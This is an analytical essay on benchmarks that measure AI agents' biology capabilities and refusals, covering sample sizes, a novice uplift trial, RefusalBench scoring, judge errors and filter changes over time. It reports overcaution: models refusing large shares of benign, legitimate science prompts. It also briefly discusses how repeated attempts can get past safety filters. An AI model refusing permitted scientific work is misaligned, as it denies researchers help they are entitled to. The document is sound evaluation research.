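Labels help a developer only if each one applies to enough tasks. Coverage is the range of work that a benchmark's tasks represent. One axis is the field, such as microbiology, virology, immunology, plant biology or synthetic biology. The other is the stage of work, which can be reading, planning, computing (including data analysis and design) or laboratory work. For example, a plant biologist who studies drought might ask an agent to summarise papers on root growth, plan a greenhouse trial, compare gene activity in two varieties and explain why a DNA test failed. The two axes form a grid in which each cell combines a field and a stage, such as planning in virology.

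Benchmarks tend to cover only some fields of biology and some stages of work. *LABBench2* (2026) has more than 1,900 tasks, from searching the literature to planning experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built *LabBench*, which is unrelated to LABBench2, from 20 decisions in real drug discovery and genomics laboratory records. The agent sees what the scientists knew at the time and has to choose the next experiment.

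### Why one score can't stand for the rest

The agents that Reilly and colleagues tested interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Even the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed, so their weakness was deciding how to use it. A tester who measured only data analysis would have overestimated how well these agents plan experiments.

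Refusals can also differ between fields because developers set rules by topic. If a company blocks most questions about dangerous viruses but few about plant biology, its overall refusal rate will be inaccurate for both fields. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has had uneven results across fields.

A benchmark that covers few fields may be enough to rank models by ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, remarks that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains. If so, a model that beats another in virology will usually beat it in genetics too. But a ranking doesn't show how well even the best model does in either field, and a model's skill in a field doesn't reliably predict what its developer's filters block there.

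### The price of breadth

Covering more fields and stages of work with the same number of tasks leaves fewer tasks for each combination. If BioSecBench-Refusal's 107 tasks were spread evenly over seven fields and split equally between legitimate and hazardous tasks, each field would have about eight of each kind. Even LifeSciBench, with 750 tasks, averages only about 15 for each combination of its seven fields and seven workflows.

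Suppose a configuration refuses four of eight legitimate virology tasks. The measured refusal rate is 50%, but the true rate for tasks of that kind could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty in small samples, has these two ends:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured share, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With four refusals in eight tasks, the interval runs from about 22% to 78%, so the filter might block less than a quarter of legitimate virology or more than three-quarters.

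Comparing two cells is even harder. A gap as large as six refusals out of eight tasks in virology and two out of eight in plant biology could be due to chance. If the eight refusals fell at random among the 16 tasks, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time.

Running the same tasks again doesn't solve the problem. Three runs of each task give 24 results, and a tester who treated them as 24 separate tasks would get a narrower interval, from 31% to 69%. That would be a mistake, because a filter that blocks a task once will usually block it again. If there are *k* tasks with *m* runs each, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task, the results are worth about this many independent tasks:

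*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.8, the 24 runs give about as much information as nine tasks run once each, and a thousand runs of each task would give only as much as ten. Repeated runs show how consistently a configuration handles those eight tasks, but they add almost no information about virology requests that the benchmark doesn't include.

The same thing seems to happen with grading criteria. Each of the 20 LabBench tasks has 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria, for a total of more than 400. If the criteria were independent, GPT-6 Astra's score of 40.8% would have a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 46%. Reilly and colleagues report a wider interval, 34% to 48%, presumably because an agent that misreads a project fails many of that project's criteria together.

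Reporting results by field and by stage takes fewer tasks than reporting them for every combination of the two. The table below assumes 280 legitimate tasks, spread evenly over seven fields and four stages, and an agent that refuses half of them.

| Breakdown | Tasks in each group | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 280 | 6 points |
| By stage | 70 | 11 points |
| By field | 40 | 15 points |
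| By field and stage | 10 | 26 points |

With these margins, the benchmark can show whether a filter blocks one field or stage far more than the others. It could miss a problem confined to one cell, such as a filter that lets virologists analyse data but stops them when they plan an experiment. Reducing every cell's margin to 10 points would take about 93 legitimate tasks in each of the 28 cells, or about 2,600 in total, plus the same number of hazardous tasks.

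Few teams could pay experts to write that many, so they should decide in advance which few combinations of field and stage matter and write enough tasks for each. A company that sells an agent to vaccine laboratories might choose planning and computing in virology and immunology. Writing 40 legitimate and 40 hazardous tasks for each of those four cells, 320 in total, would give margins of error of about 15 points. Spreading the same 320 tasks over the whole grid would leave fewer than six of each kind per cell.

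Choosing in advance also protects against false discoveries. A full grid has 56 refusal rates, one for legitimate and one for hazardous tasks in each cell. On average, about three of their intervals would miss the true rate by chance, and someone searching the grid for the most striking result could easily pick one of those.

A few tasks in the other cells are still useful for detecting outright blocks. If a configuration refused all eight tasks in a cell, the Wilson interval for its refusal rate would run from 68% to 100%, which is enough to justify a closer look. Even so few tasks can also reveal omissions, as they did for the BioTIER theme on which most models refused nothing.

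### How ABC-Bench chose its tasks

ABC-Bench, which measures what agents can do rather than what they refuse, has only three tasks, each with up to ten variations. Liu and colleagues set out seven principles for capability benchmarks, most of which would also suit a refusal benchmark.

| Principle | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Test abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, and reveal as little hazardous information as possible | Right for a capability test. A refusal benchmark also needs legitimate tasks. |
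| Test models as agents, with tools | Sound, because scientists increasingly use them that way. Results from one harness may not apply to another. |
| Cover diverse abilities across benchmarks as a group | Realistic, since no team can cover everything, but it makes nobody responsible for the gaps. |
| Match tasks to the steps on a path to harm | Very useful for thinking about risk, but easy to over-interpret if important steps are missing. |
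| Score objectively and reproducibly, preferably with a program | Makes results easy to check, but favours work done in code over work that needs judgement. |
| Make tests quick to run on many models | Necessary at the current pace of releases, though it excludes most laboratory work. |
| Specify human baselines precisely | Essential for interpreting a score, and the principle ABC-Bench follows least well. |

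In one task, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join, which is routine work in molecular biology. In another, it writes a script for a pipetting robot. The third task tests an ability that could help someone get past a safeguard against the misuse of biology.

The table gives average scores on the two ordinary tasks, from 0 to 1. An asterisk means that the model refused at least half the samples. Liu and colleagues left the refused samples out of the average.

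| | Designing pieces of DNA | Writing a robot script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | 1.00 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Both tasks belong to molecular biology, and an agent can do both by writing code, but models that did well at one did not reliably do well at the other. Claude Sonnet 4 came second in designing DNA and last in scripting the robot. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.35. Eight models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the results don't support using one task as a substitute for the other.

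Refusals make the comparison less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 earned its perfect score on the 42% of DNA samples it didn't refuse, so we don't know how it would have done on the rest. On the hazardous task, three models refused every sample and a fourth refused about 90%. The other four had average scores between 0.39 and 0.78, compared with 0.22 for the experts. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are better at applying well-documented methods than at inventing new ones. That is plausible, but only one of their tasks required inventing a method.

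### How good were the experts?

The experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They earned $200 per task and worked a total of 175 person-hours. Every model beat the median expert on every task it attempted, but this result is less impressive than it sounds.

On the DNA design task, the published average and percentiles imply that seven of the 12 experts scored close to zero and the other five scored about 0.75 or more. A model could therefore beat the median expert with a very low score. The five higher-scoring experts did at least as well as Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

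So many scores near zero suggest that people struggled with the task for reasons other than biology. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would normally do this job by hand or with dedicated design software, whereas the test required a Python script. They also suspect that motivation and coding ability explain some of the variation. However, the experts worked from an older version of the instructions that contained more hints, which gave them an advantage over the models. As Liu and colleagues suggest, a better baseline would let biologists use their usual tools.

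The benchmark's only laboratory test was three runs on a physical robot. All three succeeded, a better record than the same model had in simulation. Liu and colleagues think the model often failed to check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the human assistant's error messages prompted it to make corrections. A little unskilled help may therefore raise a model's practical performance above its benchmark score. Still, by the Wilson formula, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%. The runs also used a commercial kit and the test DNA that came with it, so they were easier than much real research.

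### A trial with novices

The robot runs tested an AI system with a helpful assistant and did not test how well a novice does with help from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial that Marshall and colleagues cite when they discuss uplift. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

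The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups got safety training and a list of goals, but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The five tasks used low-risk materials to test skills that someone would need to make a virus. Success meant completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

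| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, significantly more of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (80% compared with 63%). AI users also tended to get further before they failed, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

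The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

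The results also show why it is risky to estimate the chance of completing a whole path to harm from success rates on its steps. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each, but the separate success rates can be multiplied this way only if the tasks are independent. Multiplying them gives about 2% for the AI group and 1% for the internet group, whereas 5.2% and 6.6% finished all three. The same capable people probably succeeded at several tasks, and participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. Multiplying a benchmark's scores for each step could likewise underestimate the chance of completing the path severalfold.

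### Was it the hands or the advice?

One explanation for the AI group's poor results is that laboratory work takes practical skill that text can't teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) presents a good deal of evidence for this.

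Researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND used the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks in their November reanalysis. They looked closely at DNA assembly, the only task on which the AI group did worse. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method. These choices are a computing problem, so one would expect AI to help.

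Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, 27 used the wrong DNA in their final attempt and four others used the wrong method, according to their notebooks. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The trial originally counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which put the success rate at 21% and suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many participants had requested several options, only some of which were right.

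The 41% success rate may be too high for the others, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA, or 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. Good advice could have noticeably increased success on this task, although few participants in either group completed virus production.

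Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That forecast is reasonable, but their evidence is about the quality of the advice and doesn't show how many novices would follow better advice successfully in a laboratory.

More recent studies of novices have looked at earlier stages of work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave computer-based biology tasks to novices with AI models and novices with only the internet. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, though accuracy on questions and success in a laboratory aren't directly comparable. In November 2026, Reflection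 AI reported a small trial with novices, but it covered only planning, and the company's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

### From scores to risk

METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, explains that companies could once cite below-expert benchmark scores as evidence against serious risk. This worked because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help much with the work, provided it isn't refusing or underperforming. High scores don't support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's o3 was already beating most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test when the trial began, and it was one of the models the novices used.

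Expert authorship may partly explain that gap. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write many benchmark questions in technical language, yet people often treat the scores as a guide to how much a novice could achieve. A novice may leave out an essential detail, fail to notice a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. A benchmark intended to measure risk from novices should therefore include questions in novices' own words, as Ackerman and colleagues' bacterial benchmark does.

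Trials also have gaps in coverage. This one tested only novices, and it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It may also have underestimated how much AI can help people who have had more time to learn to use it. METR expects studies of expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

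Time is a bigger obstacle to running trials than money. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the predecessor of *LABBench2*. But the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean in practice, and using benchmarks to test each model in between.

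A benchmark built on that plan could quickly show whether a new model is better at the digital parts of biology and whether its safeguards have become stricter or looser. It couldn't estimate the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people try, what materials they can get and whether anyone stops them. The link between hard questions and danger is also partly an assumption. Ellison and colleagues say only that the difficult tasks on which recent models have gained most are "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

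Developers need to build safeguards before that uncertainty is resolved. METR notes that recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that started only after a trial had found serious uplift would be too late. METR also expects that using classifiers early will help developers find and reduce refusals of legitimate science.

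## Scoring refusals

A developer who wants to reduce refusals of legitimate science has to summarize thousands of responses in a few numbers. The most obvious number, the share of requests that the system refuses, can be misleading. In RefusalBench, Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the prompts, more than any other model, but it refused harmless ones almost as often as hazardous ones.

### How RefusalBench works

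Weidener and colleagues released RefusalBench in May 2026. They work for a company that builds AI for science, so they have a commercial reason to care about over-refusal, as LatchBio does. RefusalBench has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set ask for the same task, such as designing a binder, and differ only in the target protein. The benchmark uses database tags to classify each target as benign, borderline or dual-use.

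If a model consistently answers the benign version of a prompt and refuses the dual-use version, the target must have caused the refusal. The researchers also checked that prompts in the three tiers were similar in length and that no technical term appeared in only one tier. The design can't show whether a model worked out what a protein does or merely recognised its name.

The researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models. Three other language models judged the responses by majority vote, and no judge assessed a model from its own company. The researchers later added an NVIDIA model and used a different panel of two judges for it, because one of the original three was also from NVIDIA.

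The 15 plainly harmful prompts serve as a control. They are requests for actionable instructions with no stated defensive or medical purpose. The researchers expect any careful model to refuse these at least 95% of the time. Eight models met that threshold, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts.

The control prompts help explain low refusal rates in the main test. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of dual-use prompts but 96% of control prompts, so it can recognise an openly harmful request, and its leniency on dual-use prompts may be a deliberate policy. DeepSeek V3.2 refused 1.3% of each, which looks more like a lack of safeguards.

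Fifteen prompts are too few to estimate a refusal rate precisely, though. For models that refused all 75 attempts, the published 95% interval has a lower bound of 95%. Counting the five attempts at each prompt as one observation reduces that bound to 80%.

### Youden's J

Youden's J is the standard name for *h* − *l*, the refusal rate on hazardous prompts minus the rate on benign ones. It comes from diagnostic medicine, where it summarises how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones. A perfect score is 1.

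| Model | All prompts refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Kimi and Llama are at opposite ends of the ranking by refusal rate, but each refuses dual-use and benign prompts at similar rates. Grok ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J.

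Each tier has only 47 prompts, so small differences in J are unreliable. If the five attempts again count as one observation, Grok's score has a 95% margin of error of about 0.12, slightly more than its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 in second place. Its lead over Kimi is far too large to be due to chance.

J can also show that a stricter filter has brought no measurable benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt and about 33% of the benign ones, for a J of 0.67. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them benign, and its J fell to 0.23. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration. They are right about these prompts, but the benchmark could not have shown any improvement in dual-use refusals, because the earlier models already refused every dual-use prompt. If the new filter also caught more disguised hazards, like those in BioSecBench-Refusal, this test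 would not have detected the improvement.

Outside biology, too, a model that refuses often can still give unsafe answers. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on general safety prompts. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of toxic ones.

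### Which prompts count as hazardous?

J depends heavily on the choice of hazardous prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scores 0.13 with the dual-use tier and 0.92 with the control prompts. The main results in the RefusalBench paper use the dual-use tier, which Weidener and colleagues consider harder and more relevant to biosecurity. Their online table uses the control prompts, although it describes this version as the paper's headline metric. Gemini ranks eighth of 19 models by the paper's main version and third of 22 in the online table, so a J score quoted from RefusalBench is ambiguous unless the version is given.

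The dual-use tier penalises help with antidotes. The control prompts are also flawed, because they state their harmful aim openly, so a model that only checked for alarming words could do well on them.

The researchers also scored the control prompts differently, replacing the judges with a program that searched the first 600 characters of each response for refusal phrases. In a check on 150 responses from the main test, the program and the judges disagreed on four, all hedged refusals that the program missed.

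The control may therefore underestimate refusals by models that tend to deflect requests instead of declining them. GPT-5.4 Mini deflected more dual-use prompts than any other model and was the only one that did clearly worse on the control version of J (0.06, compared with 0.38). Deflections probably explain only part of that gap, because the model openly refused 27% of dual-use prompts and the program found refusals on only 11% of the control prompts.

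### Partial help

The judges placed each response on a five-step scale. The examples below use a hypothetical, harmless request for a plan to design a protein that binds EGFR.

| Step | Example | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Gives the whole plan | 52.8% |
| Partial compliance | Lists the stages but withholds the software settings, with a warning | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal | Explains what EGFR does instead | 1.1% |
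| Direct refusal | Declines to help with protein design | 29.1% |
| Non-responsive | Breaks off after a few words | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues define "strict refusal" inconsistently. They count direct refusals and non-responses in their methods section, but direct and indirect refusals in their results section. In a supplement, they say that the main test counted all three. The overall refusal rate is between 30% and 32% whichever definition is used, but the definition can change an individual model's rate more. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 31%, 42% or 46%, depending on the definition. The published J scores use direct and indirect refusals.

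All of these definitions treat partial compliance the same as full compliance. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly complied with at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly complied with 64% and fully with 16%.

It is unclear how much of this hedging was a response to danger. The nine models gave 540 partial answers to dual-use prompts, and only about a third included a safety-related reason. Across all models, hedging was slightly more common on benign prompts than on dual-use ones, partly because the strictest models refused the dual-use prompts outright. The researchers haven't yet assessed the content of the partial answers, which they say could range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to harmless general information.

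Gemini refused 17% of dual-use prompts if partial answers count as help, and 81% if they count as refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half a refusal when it measures false refusals, and the same rule would put Gemini at 49%. Counting it as half is reasonable for a benign request, since the user still got something useful, but arbitrary for a hazardous one, because harm doesn't rise in proportion to the share of the question answered. A missing detail might make the answer useless, or the user might find that detail in a textbook.

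BioTIER's rule is clearer. Marshall and colleagues count a response as an answer if it contains the specific content the user requested, even if the response is incomplete or full of warnings. A response that gives only general or related information counts as a refusal.

Some partial help is deliberate. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* reports that the company trained GPT-5 to help as much as it could without producing unsafe output, instead of either complying fully or refusing. When a user asked for exact specifications for setting off fireworks, the older o3 supplied the figures, while GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

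BioTIER's rule would probably count GPT-5's response as a refusal. That would be fair if the user meant harm, but it would give the model no credit for helping someone who runs a licensed display. OpenAI also reports that when models trained this way do give unsafe answers, the answers are less severe, an improvement that a count of refusals can't measure.

To measure severity, testers have to grade what the answers contain. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design hazardous proteins and screened the results with specialist biology software. One model refused 42% of the requests and another refused none, yet the software flagged about 24% of the responses from each. The five models that refused more than 90% of requests produced almost no flagged designs. Among the other 27, though, models that refused more tended to produce more flagged designs,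 because the more capable models also refused more often.

The software only predicts hazards, and nobody made the proteins. But general-purpose AI judges are a poor substitute, since the best recognised only 17.5% of the designs the software flagged. A benchmark that asks for designs therefore needs specialist software or expert graders to tell a dangerous answer from a meaningless one.

### How testers detect refusals

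Blocks by a provider's filter are usually the easiest refusals to detect, because the API labels them. Marshall and colleagues look for that label first. If there isn't one, three small language models vote on whether the response is a refusal, and they were unanimous about 96% of the time. RefusalBench also records filter blocks as refusals without using its judges, whereas BioSecBench-Refusal reports them separately from the model's own refusals.

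Detecting refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes little compute but can be very inaccurate. Quan and colleagues had two people label 200 responses and found that a phrase search missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. The search classified 77.5% of the responses correctly, compared with 94% for GPT-4o as a judge. The two people had initially agreed on only 90.5% of the labels, which left little room to measure any improvement on GPT-4o. RefusalBench's phrase search did much better, perhaps because many of the refusals used standard wording.

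A response may also state a refusal but still contain the answer, or state agreement but provide no help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore label each response by what it provides, regardless of any stated refusal or agreement. Using this rule, GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on 95 of 100 responses. It was less accurate (83%) at recognising when a model had refused but supplied a useful alternative, which GPT-5's training encourages.

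Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low refusal rate. Suppose a judge recognises a share *a* of refusals and mistakes a share *b* of answers for refusals. If the true refusal rate is *r*, the measured rate will be:

*ar* + *b*(1 − *r*)

For their main test, Quan and colleagues used a cheaper judge than GPT-4o. It correctly labelled 92.6% of refusals but labelled 12.3% of answers as refusals. If a model refused 3% of benign prompts, the measured refusal rate would be 14.7% with this judge and 4.5% with GPT-4o, which mislabelled only 1.9% of answers.

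If a judge makes these errors equally often on hazardous and benign prompts, the measured J is the true J multiplied by *a* − *b*. With the cheaper judge, a true J of 0.79 would be measured as 0.63. Two benchmarks that use different judges can therefore give the same model noticeably different scores, so each should include its judge's error rates.

Judges are much less reliable at rating harm or the strength of a refusal than at deciding whether a model complied. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models help people get around unjust rules. Its AI judge and two human reviewers agreed closely on whether a model had helped, deflected or refused (kappa of about 0.9), but only moderately on whether the response was harmful (about 0.5). In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 95% of yes-or-no decisions about compliance but gave the same refusal score only 41% of the time.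 *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that human annotators also disagreed about responses that stated a limitation and then offered some help.

These results favour using a yes-or-no score as the main measure and having experts read the partial answers to hazardous requests, which are usually few enough for this to be practical. The nine models that hedged in RefusalBench gave 540 partial answers, and an expert could start by reading one attempt at each prompt.

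RefusalBench's judges gave three different labels to 257 responses. The final label was a refusal or a non-response in all but one case, and Weidener and colleagues conclude that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal. But their tie-breaking rule picks the strictest label, and any three different steps on the scale include at least one refusal or non-response. The final labels would therefore look like this even if one judge had seen full compliance. The overall rates are probably still sound, because these cases make up only about 2% of responses.

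A faulty judge can distort results far more. The researchers later repeated part of the test with different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Two of the original judges were unavailable, and one of the replacements labelled 58% of the responses it scored as non-responsive, including long technical answers. In a preliminary analysis that counted non-responses as refusals, DeepSeek R1 seemed to refuse 93% of prompts when it had no system prompt. The corrected figure was 15%. The researchers confirmed the fault by reading the responses, and every benchmark with automatic judges should include this check.

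### Rare hazards

Hazardous requests make up a much larger share of benchmarks than of ordinary use. In BioSecBench-Refusal, 43% of the tasks conceal a hazard. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests to an assistant are hazardous, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones. Its J would be 0.90, higher than that of any model in RefusalBench's main ranking.

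This filter would block 95 hazardous requests and 49,995 legitimate ones, so only about one in 527 blocked requests would be hazardous. On a benchmark with equal numbers of hazardous and legitimate tasks, the same filter would look excellent, because 95% of the tasks it blocked would be hazardous.

Another filter might catch 91% of hazardous requests and wrongly block 1% of legitimate ones, which also gives a J of 0.90. It would miss four more hazardous requests than the first filter but block 39,996 fewer legitimate ones. A developer who saw only the J scores would think the two filters were equally good.

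Small benchmarks can't measure wrongful refusals precisely enough for this purpose. Even BioFirewall's 288 legitimate requests are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%, which here would mean 9,999 blocked requests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 legitimate requests with no refusals. Developers can collect that many from their own traffic, though someone would have to confirm they were legitimate.

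### What each mistake costs

To choose between filters, a developer has to compare the harm from missed hazards with the harm from wrongful refusals. If *π* is the share of requests that are hazardous, the expected cost per request is:

*π*(1 − *h*)*C*ₘ + (1 − *π*)*lC*ᵣ

The first term is the loss from misses, and the second is the loss from wrongful refusals. *C*ₘ is the average loss per miss, and *C*ᵣ is the average loss per wrongful refusal.

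In the example above, the stricter filter blocks 9,999 more legitimate requests for each extra hazard it stops. It is the better choice only if a miss does more than 9,999 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. At that ratio, J ranks filters in the same order as expected harm. At any other ratio the orders can differ, so a developer who chooses a filter by J is making an assumption about the relative harm of the two errors, perhaps without realising it.

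A public assistant and a platform for vetted laboratories can use the same formula and reach different decisions. Suppose each can choose a strict setting, which catches 95% of hazardous requests and blocks 5% of legitimate ones, or a lenient setting, which catches 80% and blocks 0.5%. Suppose also that vetting removes nine-tenths of the hazardous requests.

| Per million requests | Public assistant | Vetted laboratory platform |
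|---|---|---|
| Hazardous requests | 100 | 10 |
| Extra hazards that the strict setting stops | 15 | 1.5 |
| Extra legitimate requests that it blocks | about 45,000 | about 45,000 |
| Extra wrongful refusals per extra hazard stopped | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |

If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the public assistant should use the strict setting and the laboratory platform the lenient one. Wrongful refusals probably also do more harm in the laboratory, because a refusal halfway through an analysis can delay a team's work, while someone who asks a chatbot about viruses out of curiosity loses little.

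A trained virologist could do more with a dangerous answer than most members of the public could, which weakens the argument for leniency. If a miss on the laboratory platform were ten times as harmful as one on the public assistant, the strict setting would be right for both. Vetting justifies a more lenient filter only if it reduces the number of hazardous requests by a larger factor than it raises the harm from each one, unless wrongful refusals also do much more harm on the laboratory platform.

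Nobody knows the true values of *π* and *C*ₘ. A miss does less harm if the attacker could have got the same answer from another model, and far more if it contributes to a pandemic. The formula also treats requests as separate, but attackers can try again. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of ten will get through about 40% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one version of a request will often block the next, and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account. The formula is still useful because developers who use it have to state these assumptions and check whether different ones would change the decision.

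Companies that build on another developer's model may not be free to choose a threshold. In the test with different system prompts, Weidener and colleagues used 12 prompts from each tier. Amazon Nova Pro refused almost nothing until they told it to refuse when in doubt, and then it refused 87%. Even if it refused every borderline and dual-use prompt, it must also have refused at least 60% of the benign ones, so its J can't have been higher than 0.40.

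The same instruction had little effect on Claude models. When the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher doing legitimate work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 62% of the benign prompts, up from 42%. A laboratory platform that runs on Claude therefore can't rely on a system prompt to loosen the safeguards, and would have to ask Anthropic for different ones.

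## Testing again after release, and restricting who sees the tasks

A provider can change a product's filters at any time without renaming the model, so a refusal rate applies only to one configuration on one date. A laboratory that chose a model based on scores published in the spring may find by summer that the product has become stricter or more lenient.

### How far scores move

Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER on one leading model from each of four companies in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. The table shows how many of the 398 high-risk prompts each model refused.

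| Model | May | 2 July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |

Of the three models that changed, Gemini refused the fewest prompts in May and the most in July. Chance can't explain these changes, because even if the two runs had used separate samples of 398 prompts, the 95% margin of error for each difference would be only six or seven points. Each model also changed in a consistent direction across many themes, which suggests that the companies adjusted a whole safeguard rather than fixing one weak topic.

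All of Gemini's refusals in May came from the model, but almost all of those in July came from the API. Google had probably put a new or stricter filter in front of the model, and the model itself may not have changed.

SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly. According to its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, an increase of about 28 prompts. It refused about 99% of high-risk prompts on both dates. But on 5 November it still refused 43% of the benign prompts, which BioTIER's experts think everyone should get an answer to. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest of the 52 models in the original study, refused only 24% of them.

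Grok 4.7 became more lenient over roughly the same period. It refused 88.5% of high-risk prompts in early October and about 80% a month later, and it answered 97% to 99% of benign prompts throughout. SecureBio traced the changes in both models to the number of API refusals. Most of the other models it tracked were steady.

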